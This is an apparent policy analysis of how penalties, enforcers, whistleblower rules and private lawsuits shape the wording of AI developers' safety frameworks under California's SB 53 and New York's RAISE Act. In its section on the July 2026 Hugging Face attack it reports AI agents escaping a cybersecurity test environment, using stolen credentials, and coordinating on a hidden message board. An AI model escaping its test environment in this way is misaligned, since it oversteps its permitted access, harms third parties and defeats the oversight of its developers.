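A high maximum penalty can make skipping the test unprofitable. In the earlier cost model, a developer that skips the test under the precise clause has a 27% chance of paying the penalty. With $65 million at stake, waiting is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds about $240 million. The European maximum for a developer of this size is well above that. The state maximums are far below it unless a court counts hundreds of violations in California, or at least 80 or so in New York.

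High maximum penalties also help safety teams in disputes within their own company. A safety team that wants another week of testing can point to a possible loss of hundreds of millions of dollars when the sales team wants to keep the launch date.

But a high maximum penalty also makes precise wording more expensive. In the cost model, precision cost $63 million a year when the penalty was $1.5 billion. With a high maximum alone, developers may therefore take care to keep the promises that remain but make fewer that are worth enforcing, while with a low maximum they may make clear promises that they can afford to break.

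Whether the maximum penalty should be high or low depends on how developers would behave without the threat. If most would run the tests anyway, the information from clear promises is worth more than the deterrence, and the maximum should be low. If competition has made a week's delay intolerable, clear promises backed by a $1 million penalty will mostly make breaches visible rather than prevent them.

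### Losses beyond the fine

Supporters of low maximum fines can reply that the fine is the smallest part of the punishment. After a proved breach, a developer might lose customers, investors and government contracts, and face further lawsuits. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with existential risk, told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine sends a message to technology companies because they operate in a "very transactional" way.

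For a company with annual revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, losing 1% of sales would cost $680 million. That is more than enough to make a week's delay worthwhile in the example above.

However, a loss that follows from a proved breach affects wording in the same way as a fine. Given the earlier 4.2-percentage-point difference in the chance of a proved breach, a $680 million loss makes the precise clause about $29 million a year more expensive, nearly three times the $10 million benefit assumed in the example. A reputational loss large enough to deter breaches can therefore also be large enough to push developers towards vague wording, even where the fine is tiny.

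The exception is a loss that follows from dangerous conduct regardless of what the framework promised. Customers who leave after a model escapes its test environment may not care which clause the developer broke. The suit against OpenAI is partly an example. Its caption cites California's unfair competition and nuisance statutes, and a claim that unsafe testing is a public nuisance doesn't require a broken framework clause. But the California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its controls and failed to follow its internal policies. Those allegations depend on what the company said, so they give other developers a reason to say less.

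### Other penalty scales

A lawmaker who wants to deter serious breaches without punishing exact wording can change how the penalty varies, as well as its maximum.

**Revenue-linked penalties.** A penalty set as a percentage of revenue grows with the company, whereas a $1 million maximum becomes a weaker deterrent every year. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A small laboratory with a very dangerous model would face a small maximum, while a conglomerate could face one based on advertising or retail sales. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto warned of a similar problem with using company size to decide whom a law covers, because size may not distinguish a company's AI work from the rest of its business. SB 1047 avoided that problem by tying the penalty to training cost, but it would have lowered the penalty for a developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally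 dangerous model.

**Graduated penalties.** SB 53's July draft based the maximum penalty on what the developer knew and how much danger it created. A similar scale with larger sums at the top could deter dangerous breaches without making precise wording too expensive for developers to keep. Suppose nine in ten departures from the precise clause are unknowing and harmless, with a $10,000 maximum, and one in ten is knowing and dangerous, with a $1.5 billion maximum. The average maximum is then about $150 million, and the precise clause adds about $6.3 million a year to expected losses. That is less than the assumed $10 million benefit, so the developer keeps the precise wording. An executive considering a deliberate and dangerous breach still faces a penalty of up to $1.5 billion.

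Basing the penalty on whether a developer knew it was in breach would reward vague wording, though, because a developer that promised "proportionate safeguards" can nearly always claim it didn't know 40 hours was too few. It might also encourage managers to avoid tests whose results they would rather not have. The law could instead base the penalty on whether the developer knew the facts, such as the score and the number of hours, and treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

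The July draft gave a developer 30 days after notice to fix its first violation in the lowest tier, and counted a late document as fixed once the developer published it. This gives developers a good reason to include exact deadlines and reporting promises in their frameworks, because doing so carries almost no legal risk. The industry groups' request for a general 60-day period goes much further, since it would also cover violations that can't be fixed. A developer can't go back and test a model before a release that has already happened, or recall model weights it has published.

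The rule should also define what counts as correction. A developer that promised 300 hours and delivered 40 could run the other 260, or it could amend the framework to require only 40. If the amendment counts, a notice from the Attorney General would encourage the developer to weaken the clause. The rule should require the developer to carry out the promise as it stood on the day of the breach, and a breach that put people at serious risk should not qualify for a correction period.

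## Relying on a public enforcer alone

In California, only the Attorney General can recover the penalty for breaking a safety framework. The office has to file a civil suit and prove the breach. District attorneys and city attorneys, who enforce many of the state's consumer laws, cannot bring this claim, and neither can customers, rival laboratories or people injured by a model.

The cost model put the chance that an authority detects and pursues a breach, d, at 0.3. With a single enforcer, d depends on how many breaches come to light, how many of those reach the Attorney General with usable evidence, and how many of those lead to a suit. Perhaps the shares are half, 80% and three-quarters, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.3. If a busy office sues over only one in ten of the cases it receives, d falls to 0.04. Developers then have little reason to keep their promises, because one that skips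 a test under the precise clause has a 3.6% chance of paying a penalty, down from 27%. They also have little reason to make their promises vague, because precise wording adds only $5,600 a year to expected losses at California's maximum penalty.

A selective enforcer discourages precise wording more, because an office with few lawyers will prefer the cases it expects to win. If it sued over three-quarters of the precise-clause breaches that reached it but only a quarter of the arguable breaches of vague clauses, precise wording would add 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of paying a penalty, compared with 4.2 before. The Attorney General could offset this by announcing that the office won't sue over a minor breach of an exact commitment if the developer discloses it promptly. Developers could rely on that announcement more than usual, because nobody else can recover the penalty.

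The office also influences wording through what it accepts. LawAI, a legal research institute, discusses AB 2013, a California law on disclosing AI training data. OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures that appear "high-level and general", while xAI argued that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. LawAI points out that if the Attorney General accepts the general disclosures, even implicitly, xAI's argument becomes much weaker. Because the Attorney General also defends state laws in court, vague documents can be convenient for the office, and it could accept vague safety frameworks for the same reason.

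### How a breach comes to light in California

SB 53 places no general duty on developers to report that they broke their own frameworks, so the Attorney General has to learn of a breach from an employee, an incident report or an outsider.

Employees are best placed to know whether a developer is following its framework. The San Francisco Public Press reported in *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* that early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or officer who raised a concern. The final law protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It would not protect a contract tester who saw the developer stop testing after 40 of the promised 300 hours. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies worried about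 trade secrets and about people using broad protections unfairly.

The Public Press criticises the law for protecting warnings about future harm only when the harm would be catastrophic. That criticism matters less for framework breaches, because breaking a framework violates the law, and the Public Press's own comparison lists violations of law among the things a covered employee can report. California's general whistleblower statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, also protects employees outside the safety team who report their employer to a government agency with reasonable cause to believe it broke a state law.

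Vague wording makes that protection less reliable. An engineer who sees 40 hours in the log has good reason to think the developer broke the precise biological-weapons clause. Under the vague version, the engineer has to judge whether 40 hours was "proportionate", and a court might later find that judgment unreasonable. Staff may also fear financial losses. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that staff could lose all their equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. According to the Public Press, SB 53 does not mention such clawbacks.

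Incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The San Francisco news site Mission Local describes the rule as covering a limited set of events that occur outside evaluations, such as dangerously deceptive model behaviour, injury or death. Skipping a promised test is not such an event, so a developer could ignore much of its framework and have no incident to report. The act allows the office to share reports with other agencies but does not require it to.

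Outsiders can compare a framework with the summaries the developer publishes at each release. They can notice a missing document, but they'll rarely notice that the developer tested for fewer hours than it promised, especially if it has redacted the promised number.

### Why the OpenAI hack fell outside the reporting rule

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested these channels. OpenAI had told its models to hack as part of a cybersecurity test, and they left the test environment to look for the answers. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that they broke into Hugging Face partly with stolen credentials. About 1,200 agents found a hidden message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

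Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The agents had escaped during an evaluation, and the harm was to computer systems. State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident.

Snow's answer concerned only the duty to report an incident. Whether OpenAI followed its own framework while testing the models is a separate question under SB 53, and one for the Attorney General.

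A wider reporting rule would not have solved the whole problem, because a company can report only the incidents it knows about. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. According to the California Attorney General's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

OpenAI then let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Mission Local reports that the company limited them to an 18-day period starting on 26 June, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. Someone checking adherence to a framework would need to know both. SB 53 requires no outside audit, so OpenAI could set these terms.

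The Attorney General can demand records, but the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) replied that the company had engaged constructively and that the suit singled it out over a problem at every major laboratory.

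If the allegation is true, the earlier guess that 80% of known breaches reach the Attorney General with usable evidence is too high. Precise wording would make a breach easier to prove, since a test score and a time log can be enough. Lawmakers could also require developers to keep those records and produce them on request.

### The enforcement record

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public report of a court imposing a penalty under SB 53. Snow's statement is the closest to a public refusal to act, but his office cannot recover the penalty. At the same hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

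The Midas Project's September complaint against OpenAI was its second. The first, in February, concerned the model GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI denied a breach, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Neither complaint has led to a publicly reported penalty.

Public officials moved faster after the hack:

- On 3 August, 15 states demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena three weeks later.
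- California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena around the end of September, as the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records. Attorney General Rob Bonta also said that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic, Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.
- On 14 October, eight other state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that many of the claims echoed earlier ones against Meta.
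- On 16 November, Bonta sued. The suit seeks a court order to stop the risky activities as well as money, Barmann reports.

Three states have framework laws, and none of them is among the eight that sued in October. The caption of California's complaint does not cite SB 53. So far, attorneys general have mostly used older, broader laws, and the hack drew their attention because it was dramatic and public. No known penalty has followed a quiet breach, such as 40 hours of testing where the framework promised 300. A drafter estimating d should therefore use a much lower figure for quiet breaches than for breaches that lead to a public incident.

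Bonta also has influence that does not depend on a breach, but only when a company needs his office's cooperation. In October 2025, his office obtained safety concessions from OpenAI while negotiating over the company's restructuring, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). The office also has other AI problems to pursue. In February 2026, it was investigating sexual images made with xAI's chatbot while Bonta was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

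### New York's additional office

From January 2027, developers will generally have 72 hours to report safety incidents to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office may pass reports on, but any case against a developer for breaking its framework has to come from the Attorney General.

Staff who read every framework and incident report could learn to recognise a suspicious change or a missing test, which a general prosecutor might overlook. But they will depend on developers for information and may hesitate to refer a company whose cooperation they need. The Attorney General could also decline a referral because the evidence is too technical or another case looks more urgent. A lawmaker could reduce both problems by requiring their office to refer every apparent breach and to publish yearly counts of referrals and their outcomes.

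The Public Press reports that New York relies on its existing whistleblower law, which protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific public danger. That law, Labor Law section 740, also covers former employees and independent contractors, so the contract tester in the California example would have more protection in New York when reporting the missing hours.

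### The Federal Trade Commission as a second enforcer

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act on a broken promise even without a law requiring AI safety frameworks, because federal law bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and concerns something that affects their choices. The agency has long applied this test to privacy policies, such as when a company promises not to share its users' data and then shares it.

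A framework that promises outside testing could mislead customers in the same way if the developer never arranges the testing. Deception law also covers promises made outside the framework, as does SB 53's own ban on misleading statements. Deception law is less useful against vague promises, because a reasonable customer learns little from "appropriate safeguards". A vague statement can still be deceptive if it creates a false overall impression, but that is harder to prove.

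The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It can instead obtain an order governing the company's future conduct and seek penalties if the company violates it. In 2012, Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. For a developer with no earlier order, the immediate consequences of an FTC case may therefore be mostly legal fees, bad publicity and years of supervision.

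The FTC began examining AI developers in the summer of 2026. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency was seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. If the FTC obtains these documents, it can compare the companies' promises with their records, much as a prosecutor would in a case over a safety framework. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026) that the agency also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent demands to people at other companies. Anthropic said the probe could lead to significant costs and changes to its models' design.

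A second enforcer makes action against a breach more likely. If the Attorney General has a 30% chance of pursuing a breach and the FTC independently has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one will is 37%. But r, the chance of a penalty for vague wording, stays close to zero, so the FTC's involvement may encourage both better conduct and vaguer documents.

*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reports that the investigations were growing as companies began adopting a self-regulatory safety scheme from President Donald Trump. If developers publicly promise to follow that scheme, the FTC could treat a broken promise as deception. Whether it does will depend partly on the priorities of the Trump administration, which has tried to stop states from regulating AI.

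### Federal attempts to override state law

Trump's executive order of December 2025 provides for lawsuits against state AI laws and threatens to withhold broadband funding from states that don't comply, the Public Press reports. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. A court would have to find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal rule, or Congress would have to pass a statute that overrides the law.

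State AI laws already face federal challenges. By May 2026, the Justice Department and xAI were challenging Colorado's AI law in court, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications, opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws. Bonta opposed the inquiry and joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general against a similar proposal in Congress, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. Barmann reports that when Bonta sued OpenAI in November, Congress was still considering a comprehensive federal AI bill that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported.

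A developer can include this risk in the cost model by multiplying d by the chance that the state law survives long enough for a judgment. If that chance is 70%, d falls from 0.3 to 0.21, and the expected cost of precise wording falls by 30%. The lower d also gives the developer less reason to keep precise promises. The threat of override might also reduce the benefit of precision, if the developer expects to replace its framework soon with whatever federal law requires.

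General consumer protection laws may survive even if Congress overrides state laws written for AI, depending on the wording of the federal statute. An attorney general therefore has a reason to rely on these older laws, and developers have a reason to be careful in their public statements whatever happens to SB 53.

### Evidence from privacy policies

California has had a similar arrangement for privacy since 2004. As with a framework, a company writes much of the text that authorities can later use against it. The California Online Privacy Protection Act requires commercial websites that collect personal information to post a privacy policy. A company violates the act if it breaks its policy knowingly and wilfully, or negligently and materially. Public authorities can seek up to $2,500 per violation through the state's unfair competition law.

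In 2012, California's Attorney General sued Delta Air Lines under that act because the airline's phone app had no privacy policy. The courts dismissed the suit, holding that a federal law deregulating airlines overrode the state claim.

Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, examined 15 privacy policies and sorted their vague terms into four groups:

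- conditions, such as "as needed"
- generalisations, such as "usually"
- modal words, such as "may"
- imprecise quantities, such as "some"

They asked people to compare pairs of statements and used the answers to rank the terms by vagueness. In further surveys, people were less willing to share personal information when a policy's wording was vaguer. This is some evidence that precision has a commercial benefit (B in the cost model), though survey respondents have the text in front of them, whereas most customers never read the policy.

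The European Union's privacy regulation, the GDPR, combined high maximum fines with a duty to explain data practices clearly. *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden et al., 2020) compared versions of 6,278 English-language privacy policies from before and after the regulation took effect. The policies grew considerably longer, covered more practices and, on average, became more specific, though some covered more topics in less specific terms. The study cannot separate the effect of the fines from that of the new disclosure duties because both were introduced together.

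*Regulatory Compliance with Limited Enforceability*, by Ganglmair, Krämer and Gambato, comes closer to isolating the effect of enforcement. It studies German firms, which answer to different data protection authorities depending on their state. The GDPR requires firms to disclose particular facts, which an authority can check easily, and to do so in readable language, which is harder to judge. After the law took effect, firms disclosed more, but their privacy policies did not become more readable overall. Policies were more readable where the authority had a larger budget, but the budget made no difference to how much firms disclosed.

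This evidence is at most suggestive, because budgets are not randomly assigned and a readable policy can still be vague. None of the three studies isolates the effect of penalizing a company for breaking its own promises. But the German result suggests that a duty to describe something "in detail", as New York's law requires, will improve frameworks only if an authority has enough staff to read them and object.

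## Letting private parties sue

If customers, rivals, watchdogs or injured people could sue a developer for breaking its framework, more breaches would probably reach court. Developers would also have another reason to avoid exact promises, unless the same people could sue over vague ones.

### What the state laws allow

The California Legislature reserved only SB 53's civil penalty for the Attorney General, although the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) reads the act as letting nobody else enforce it. SB 53's closing provisions also preserve "rights or remedies under existing law", so a private party may be able to sue over the same conduct under an older law.

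New York's legislators were more explicit that the amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, creates no private right of action for violations, though it too leaves existing remedies in place.

Whistleblowers are a partial exception. In California, an employee responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. The employee must show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Remedies include damages, a court order and legal fees, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

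Suppose a developer fires a safety engineer for reporting that it stopped testing after 40 of the promised 300 hours. The engineer needs only reasonable cause to believe the developer broke the law, so the engineer's lawsuit can succeed without a ruling on the framework. The lawsuit might bring the testing log into open court, where the Attorney General could read it. But winning would compensate the engineer without making the developer run the remaining 260 hours of tests.

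Everyone else has to rely on laws that predate the frameworks. Three of these laws could plausibly apply when a developer violates its framework, but there is no public report of a court deciding how any of them applies in such a case.

### California's unfair competition law

California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice". A plaintiff can show that a practice is "unlawful" by showing that it violates another statute, so a developer's failure to follow its framework might qualify because it violates SB 53. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court let a private plaintiff sue a grocery chain under this law for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute banning those sales gave the plaintiff no right to sue.

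A developer would answer that legislators wanted only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53. The plaintiff's best reply is that legislators know how to rule out this kind of suit but didn't do so in SB 53. California's consumer privacy act, by contrast, expressly stops people from basing a private suit under another law on violations of the act.

The injury requirement is a bigger obstacle. Since voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property as a result of the violation. Someone who is merely alarmed by an untested model can't sue. A few kinds of plaintiff might qualify:

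- A subscriber could claim to have paid more because the framework promised outside testing. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court accepted a similar claim from people who bought locks with false "Made in U.S.A." labels. But the subscriber must have relied on the promise, and few customers read frameworks.
- A rival laboratory could claim that it lost sales by testing properly while the defendant released early. It might win an order to stop the practice but probably no money, because restitution returns only what the defendant took from the plaintiff.
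- A watchdog could point to staff time that it diverted to counter the practice. The court accepted this kind of injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as the organisation didn't spend the time preparing the lawsuit.

A private plaintiff can win an injunction or restitution under this law, but not damages. Restitution could still exceed SB 53's penalty. If a million subscribers each paid $240 a year and the false promise accounted for 2% of the price, the developer would owe $4.8 million for one year.

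Vague promises are safer for the developer here, much as they are under the Federal Trade Commission's deception test. A subscriber would struggle to claim they paid extra for "proportionate safeguards". New York's nearest equivalent, section 349 of its General Business Law, lets consumers sue over materially misleading conduct that injured them. It has no "unlawful" category, so a plaintiff there would have to show that the developer made a deceptive statement, not just that it broke its framework.

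### Securities fraud

The usual federal claim is under Rule 10b-5. An investor has to prove that the company knowingly or recklessly made a materially false statement, or left out a fact whose omission made its statements misleading. The investor must also have relied on the deception in buying or selling, and lost money because of it. This last element is called loss causation. Furchtgott and Partnoy describe the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo*, which held that paying an inflated price is not enough to prove it and that the investor has to connect the later loss to the deception.

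Suppose a listed developer tells investors that it follows its framework, while executives know that it runs 40 hours of testing instead of the required 300. A newspaper reveals the shortfall and the shares fall 8%. An investor who sued over the loss would have a strong claim. The claim would be weaker if the shares fell because someone misused the model, since the investor would have to separate the effect of the hidden shortfall from that of the misuse.

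With the vague clause, the investor may not be able to establish the first element. Courts often dismiss claims over general assurances, which they call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A safe harbour also protects some forward-looking statements, but the protection can depend on whether the company adds meaningful cautionary language. A lawyer might therefore follow "we will run 300 hours of outside testing" with a warning that tests may change.

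The risk grows when a developer first sells shares to the public, because the safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings. Under section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can also sue over a materially false statement in the registration document without proving that the company knew it was false. A developer preparing an offering therefore has good reason to check every safety promise in that document and delete any it isn't sure it has kept.

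For *Does litigation change managers' beliefs*, Billings et al. (2021) collected 654 suits filed between 2001 and 2015 over earnings disclosures. Courts dismissed 53%, after almost two years on average, and the median settlement in the other cases was $9.5 million. A settlement of that size would cost a developer more than nine times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

SB 53 does not count a fall in share value as property damage. That rule applies only within SB 53, so it doesn't protect a developer from a federal securities claim.

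### Negligence

A person injured by a model can sue for negligence if the developer owed them a duty of reasonable care, breached it and thereby caused the injury. The framework would be evidence of what reasonable care required. If the developer wrote that 300 hours of attacks by outside testers were necessary before release but allowed only 40, a jury might well conclude that it was careless. The framework wouldn't settle the question, because a company can promise more than reasonable care requires.

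California law offers a stronger version of the argument. A court presumes negligence if the defendant violated a statute meant to protect people like the plaintiff from the kind of harm that occurred, and the violation caused that harm. A developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53, so an injured person could ask for the presumption. The developer would reply that SB 53 is mainly about disclosure and that legislators can't have meant each company to write its own standard of care. Both positions are reasonable, and no court is known to have ruled on the question.

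Causation would be difficult to prove in either version. The plaintiff would have to show that another 260 hours of attacks would probably have exposed the weakness, and that fixing it would have prevented the injury. The developer could also blame the criminal who misused the model, an argument that the New York act expressly preserves. Latham & Watkins report that a separate California law, AB 316, bars developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

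Precise wording matters less when private parties sue than in the other two routes. A plaintiff can use a developer's promise of 300 hours of testing as evidence, but a developer that promised only "proportionate" testing still has to persuade a jury that 40 hours was reasonable. The plaintiff could also cite a rival's framework to show what careful companies do.

### Evidence from company forecasts

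The best quantitative evidence on how private suits change company documents comes from securities research. Managers can publish a forecast of next year's earnings with an exact figure, a wide range or no number. Investors may sue over a forecast that proves too optimistic, but they may also sue a company that stayed silent about bad news. The threat of a suit could therefore lead managers to disclose more or less.

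*Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, by Houston, Lin and colleagues, examines a change that made suits harder to bring. In 1999 the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states began requiring investors to allege facts that strongly suggested "deliberate" recklessness, while other courts accepted ordinary recklessness. Class actions then fell 50% more in those states than elsewhere.

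The American Accounting Association's *Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (2019) describes a study that matched 467 companies in the nine states with 467 similar ones elsewhere and followed both groups from four years before the ruling to four years after. Companies in the nine states became about 6% less likely to publish any forecast in a given year. The two groups had started level, but three years after the ruling companies in the nine states averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, against 3.5 for the others. When a 2007 Supreme Court decision made the standards more uniform, companies in the nine states became more likely to issue forecasts again.

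In this setting, managers disclosed more when they feared lawsuits. The increase was mainly in forecasts of bad news, which fits the idea that managers warn investors early to avoid being sued for staying silent. Dong and Zhang (2019), in *Litigation Risk and Corporate Voluntary Disclosure*, found that the quantity and quality of disclosure in the same states fell and rose with litigation risk. Naughton, Rusticus and colleagues (2019), in *Private Litigation Costs and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied a different ruling, which stopped investors who had bought shares on foreign exchanges from suing in US courts. Disclosure fell again, but this time for both good and bad news.

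Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018), in *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure*, found the opposite. They studied derivative suits, in which shareholders sue managers on the company's behalf and any recovery goes to the company. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states adopted laws that require shareholders to ask the board for permission before suing. Boards usually refuse, since their own members are often the defendants. Earlier research found that the laws cut derivative suits by a third.

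After the change, companies issued about 12% more earnings forecasts than companies in other states, and the forecasts became more precise. Their yearly discussions of results grew about 7% longer, and their voluntary filings rose by about 8%. Both good and bad news increased, so managers weren't using their new freedom only to publicize good news. The forecast sample was large, at 30,873 company-years, but it began in 1998, so the estimate depends on only the last five states to adopt such laws.

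The increase came from companies that had faced a high risk of being sued, and from those in industries with unpredictable sales or profits. AI developers resemble the second group. An exact promise is riskier for a laboratory that can't tell whether its biological-weapons test will still make sense next year than for a company with a stable product.

*Shareholder litigation risk and the information environment* (Boone, Fich and Griffin, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the two results. Class actions target what a company disclosed, whereas derivative suits can target many kinds of misconduct, so weakening derivative suits also changes how managers run the company. Boone and colleagues found that the laws restricting derivative suits increased disclosure but left some investors at a greater information disadvantage, while the western court ruling reduced disclosure without significantly changing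 that disadvantage. A count of forecasts, or of pages in a framework, can therefore be a poor measure of how much readers learn. Schantl and Wagenhofer still describe the effect of litigation risk on disclosure as contentious.

Evidence from companies that have been sued is more worrying for anyone who wants precise commitments. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2008), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, followed companies in 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After the lawsuits, these companies were less likely to forecast earnings or hold a conference call about them. The forecasts they still made covered shorter periods, contained fewer numbers and gave wider ranges. These forecasts were as accurate as before, which suggests that managers committed themselves to less even though they knew as much.

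In *Discussion of 'shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior'*, Lowry (2009) accepted that precision fell but questioned what the fall meant. Billings et al. later separated good news from bad. In their sample, the total number of forecasts also fell after a suit, but managers gave more warnings of bad news, and earlier. Many managers who had never issued forecasts started to, because they had learned that silence could also get them sued.

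Lawyers can also respond by adding caveats. Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, found that companies at greater risk of litigation used more cautionary language, updated it more and made it easier to read. The companies didn't remove this language when the risk fell. A developer that adds "may" and "where appropriate" during a wave of lawsuits might keep those words long afterwards.

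A company can stop forecasting, but a large frontier developer has to publish a framework, so it can commit to less only by making the text vaguer or weaker. Investors can also sometimes sue over what a company leaves out, while nobody outside government can now sue a developer under SB 53 or the RAISE Act for a vague framework. A new right to sue only over broken promises would probably lead to the wider ranges that Rogers and Van Buskirk found. To get the extra warnings in Houston and colleagues' results, lawmakers would have to let plaintiffs challenge missing detail as well.

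### France's vigilance plans

France has allowed that kind of challenge since 2017. Its duty of vigilance law covers companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. Each must publish and effectively implement a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment, including harm caused by its suppliers. The company writes the plan itself, as with an AI framework. The law requires five parts, beginning with a map that identifies, analyses and ranks the risks.

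Under France's duty of vigilance law, anyone with a sufficient interest, such as a trade union or an environmental group, can send a company formal notice that its vigilance plan is inadequate. If the company hasn't complied after three months, they can ask a court to order compliance. People harmed by a failure of vigilance can separately claim damages. Parliament also wanted a civil fine of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck it down before the law took effect because the duty was too vague to carry a punishment. The Council left in place the court orders, which enforce the same vague duty but only require future compliance.

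The leading case concerns La Poste, the French postal group. In May 2021 the union SUD PTT sent La Poste a formal notice listing gaps in its plan, and that December it sued. In December 2023 a Paris court ruled mostly for the union on the plan's wording. On appeal, the Cour d'appel de Paris upheld that ruling in full in its *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (2025).

The judges found the risk map too general. La Poste had listed broad categories of risk and repeatedly described them as "controlled" or "minor", without showing how serious each was or why it had selected them. For example, the plan mentioned workplace accidents among suppliers but not traffic offences by delivery drivers, even though La Poste was already checking drivers' licences and alcohol levels. It also left out illegal employment, which the evidence showed was a prominent risk. The judges accepted that a company can be brief as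 long as it is precise.

La Poste argued that broad wording covers every form a risk might take, and that a list of specific risk factors would reveal confidential information. AI developers could make both arguments, but the second would be weaker for them because the state laws let them redact trade secrets.

The court also rejected La Poste's progress report, which gave figures on staff absences, electric vehicles and the share of women in management but didn't explain what the plan's measures had achieved. A developer could make the same mistake by publishing dozens of test scores without connecting them to the thresholds in its framework.

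The union was much less successful when it asked for changes in conduct. The first court refused to order specific safeguards against harassment, illegal employment and psychological harm, or to make La Poste implement its existing measures against harassment and illegal employment more effectively. The union did not appeal those refusals, so the appeal judges never considered them. The courts therefore acted against vague wording but did not make La Poste promise stronger protection. A developer whose framework contains the weak biological-weapons clause might survive a similar challenge.

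"Punished" is also a strong word for what happened. Gide's *First judgment on the merits based on the French "duty of vigilance"* notes that the court ordered substantial revisions without a financial penalty. La Poste had to pay €5,000 towards the union's legal costs in each court. La Poste (2025) responded that it had carried out some of the orders while the appeal was pending.

The La Poste case took more than four years from the formal notice to the appeal judgment. La Poste publishes a new plan almost every year, so the appeal judges were ruling on an old one. A similar delay would be a serious problem for AI frameworks, since a developer could release several generations of models before a court decided whether the first framework was precise enough.

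Other claimants had trouble getting that far. According to Morgan Lewis' *The First French Court Rulings on the Duty of Vigilance* (2024), by March 2024 courts had found only the La Poste claim admissible and had rejected suits against TotalEnergies and the former Suez group because of defects in the formal notice. An appeal court revived the TotalEnergies case that June. In *Environmental Law 2025*, Epelbaum, Vauthier and Joly (2025) describe a dispute over the plan of SNCF, the national railway, in which labour organisations weakened their case by making allegations that were not specific enough.

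The French experience shows that judges can tell a vague plan from a precise one when a statute gives them a test, such as whether the plan ranks its risks. One decided case isn't enough to show whether other French companies now write more precisely, and it gives little guidance on damages, which were not at issue.

### Four designs for a private right to sue

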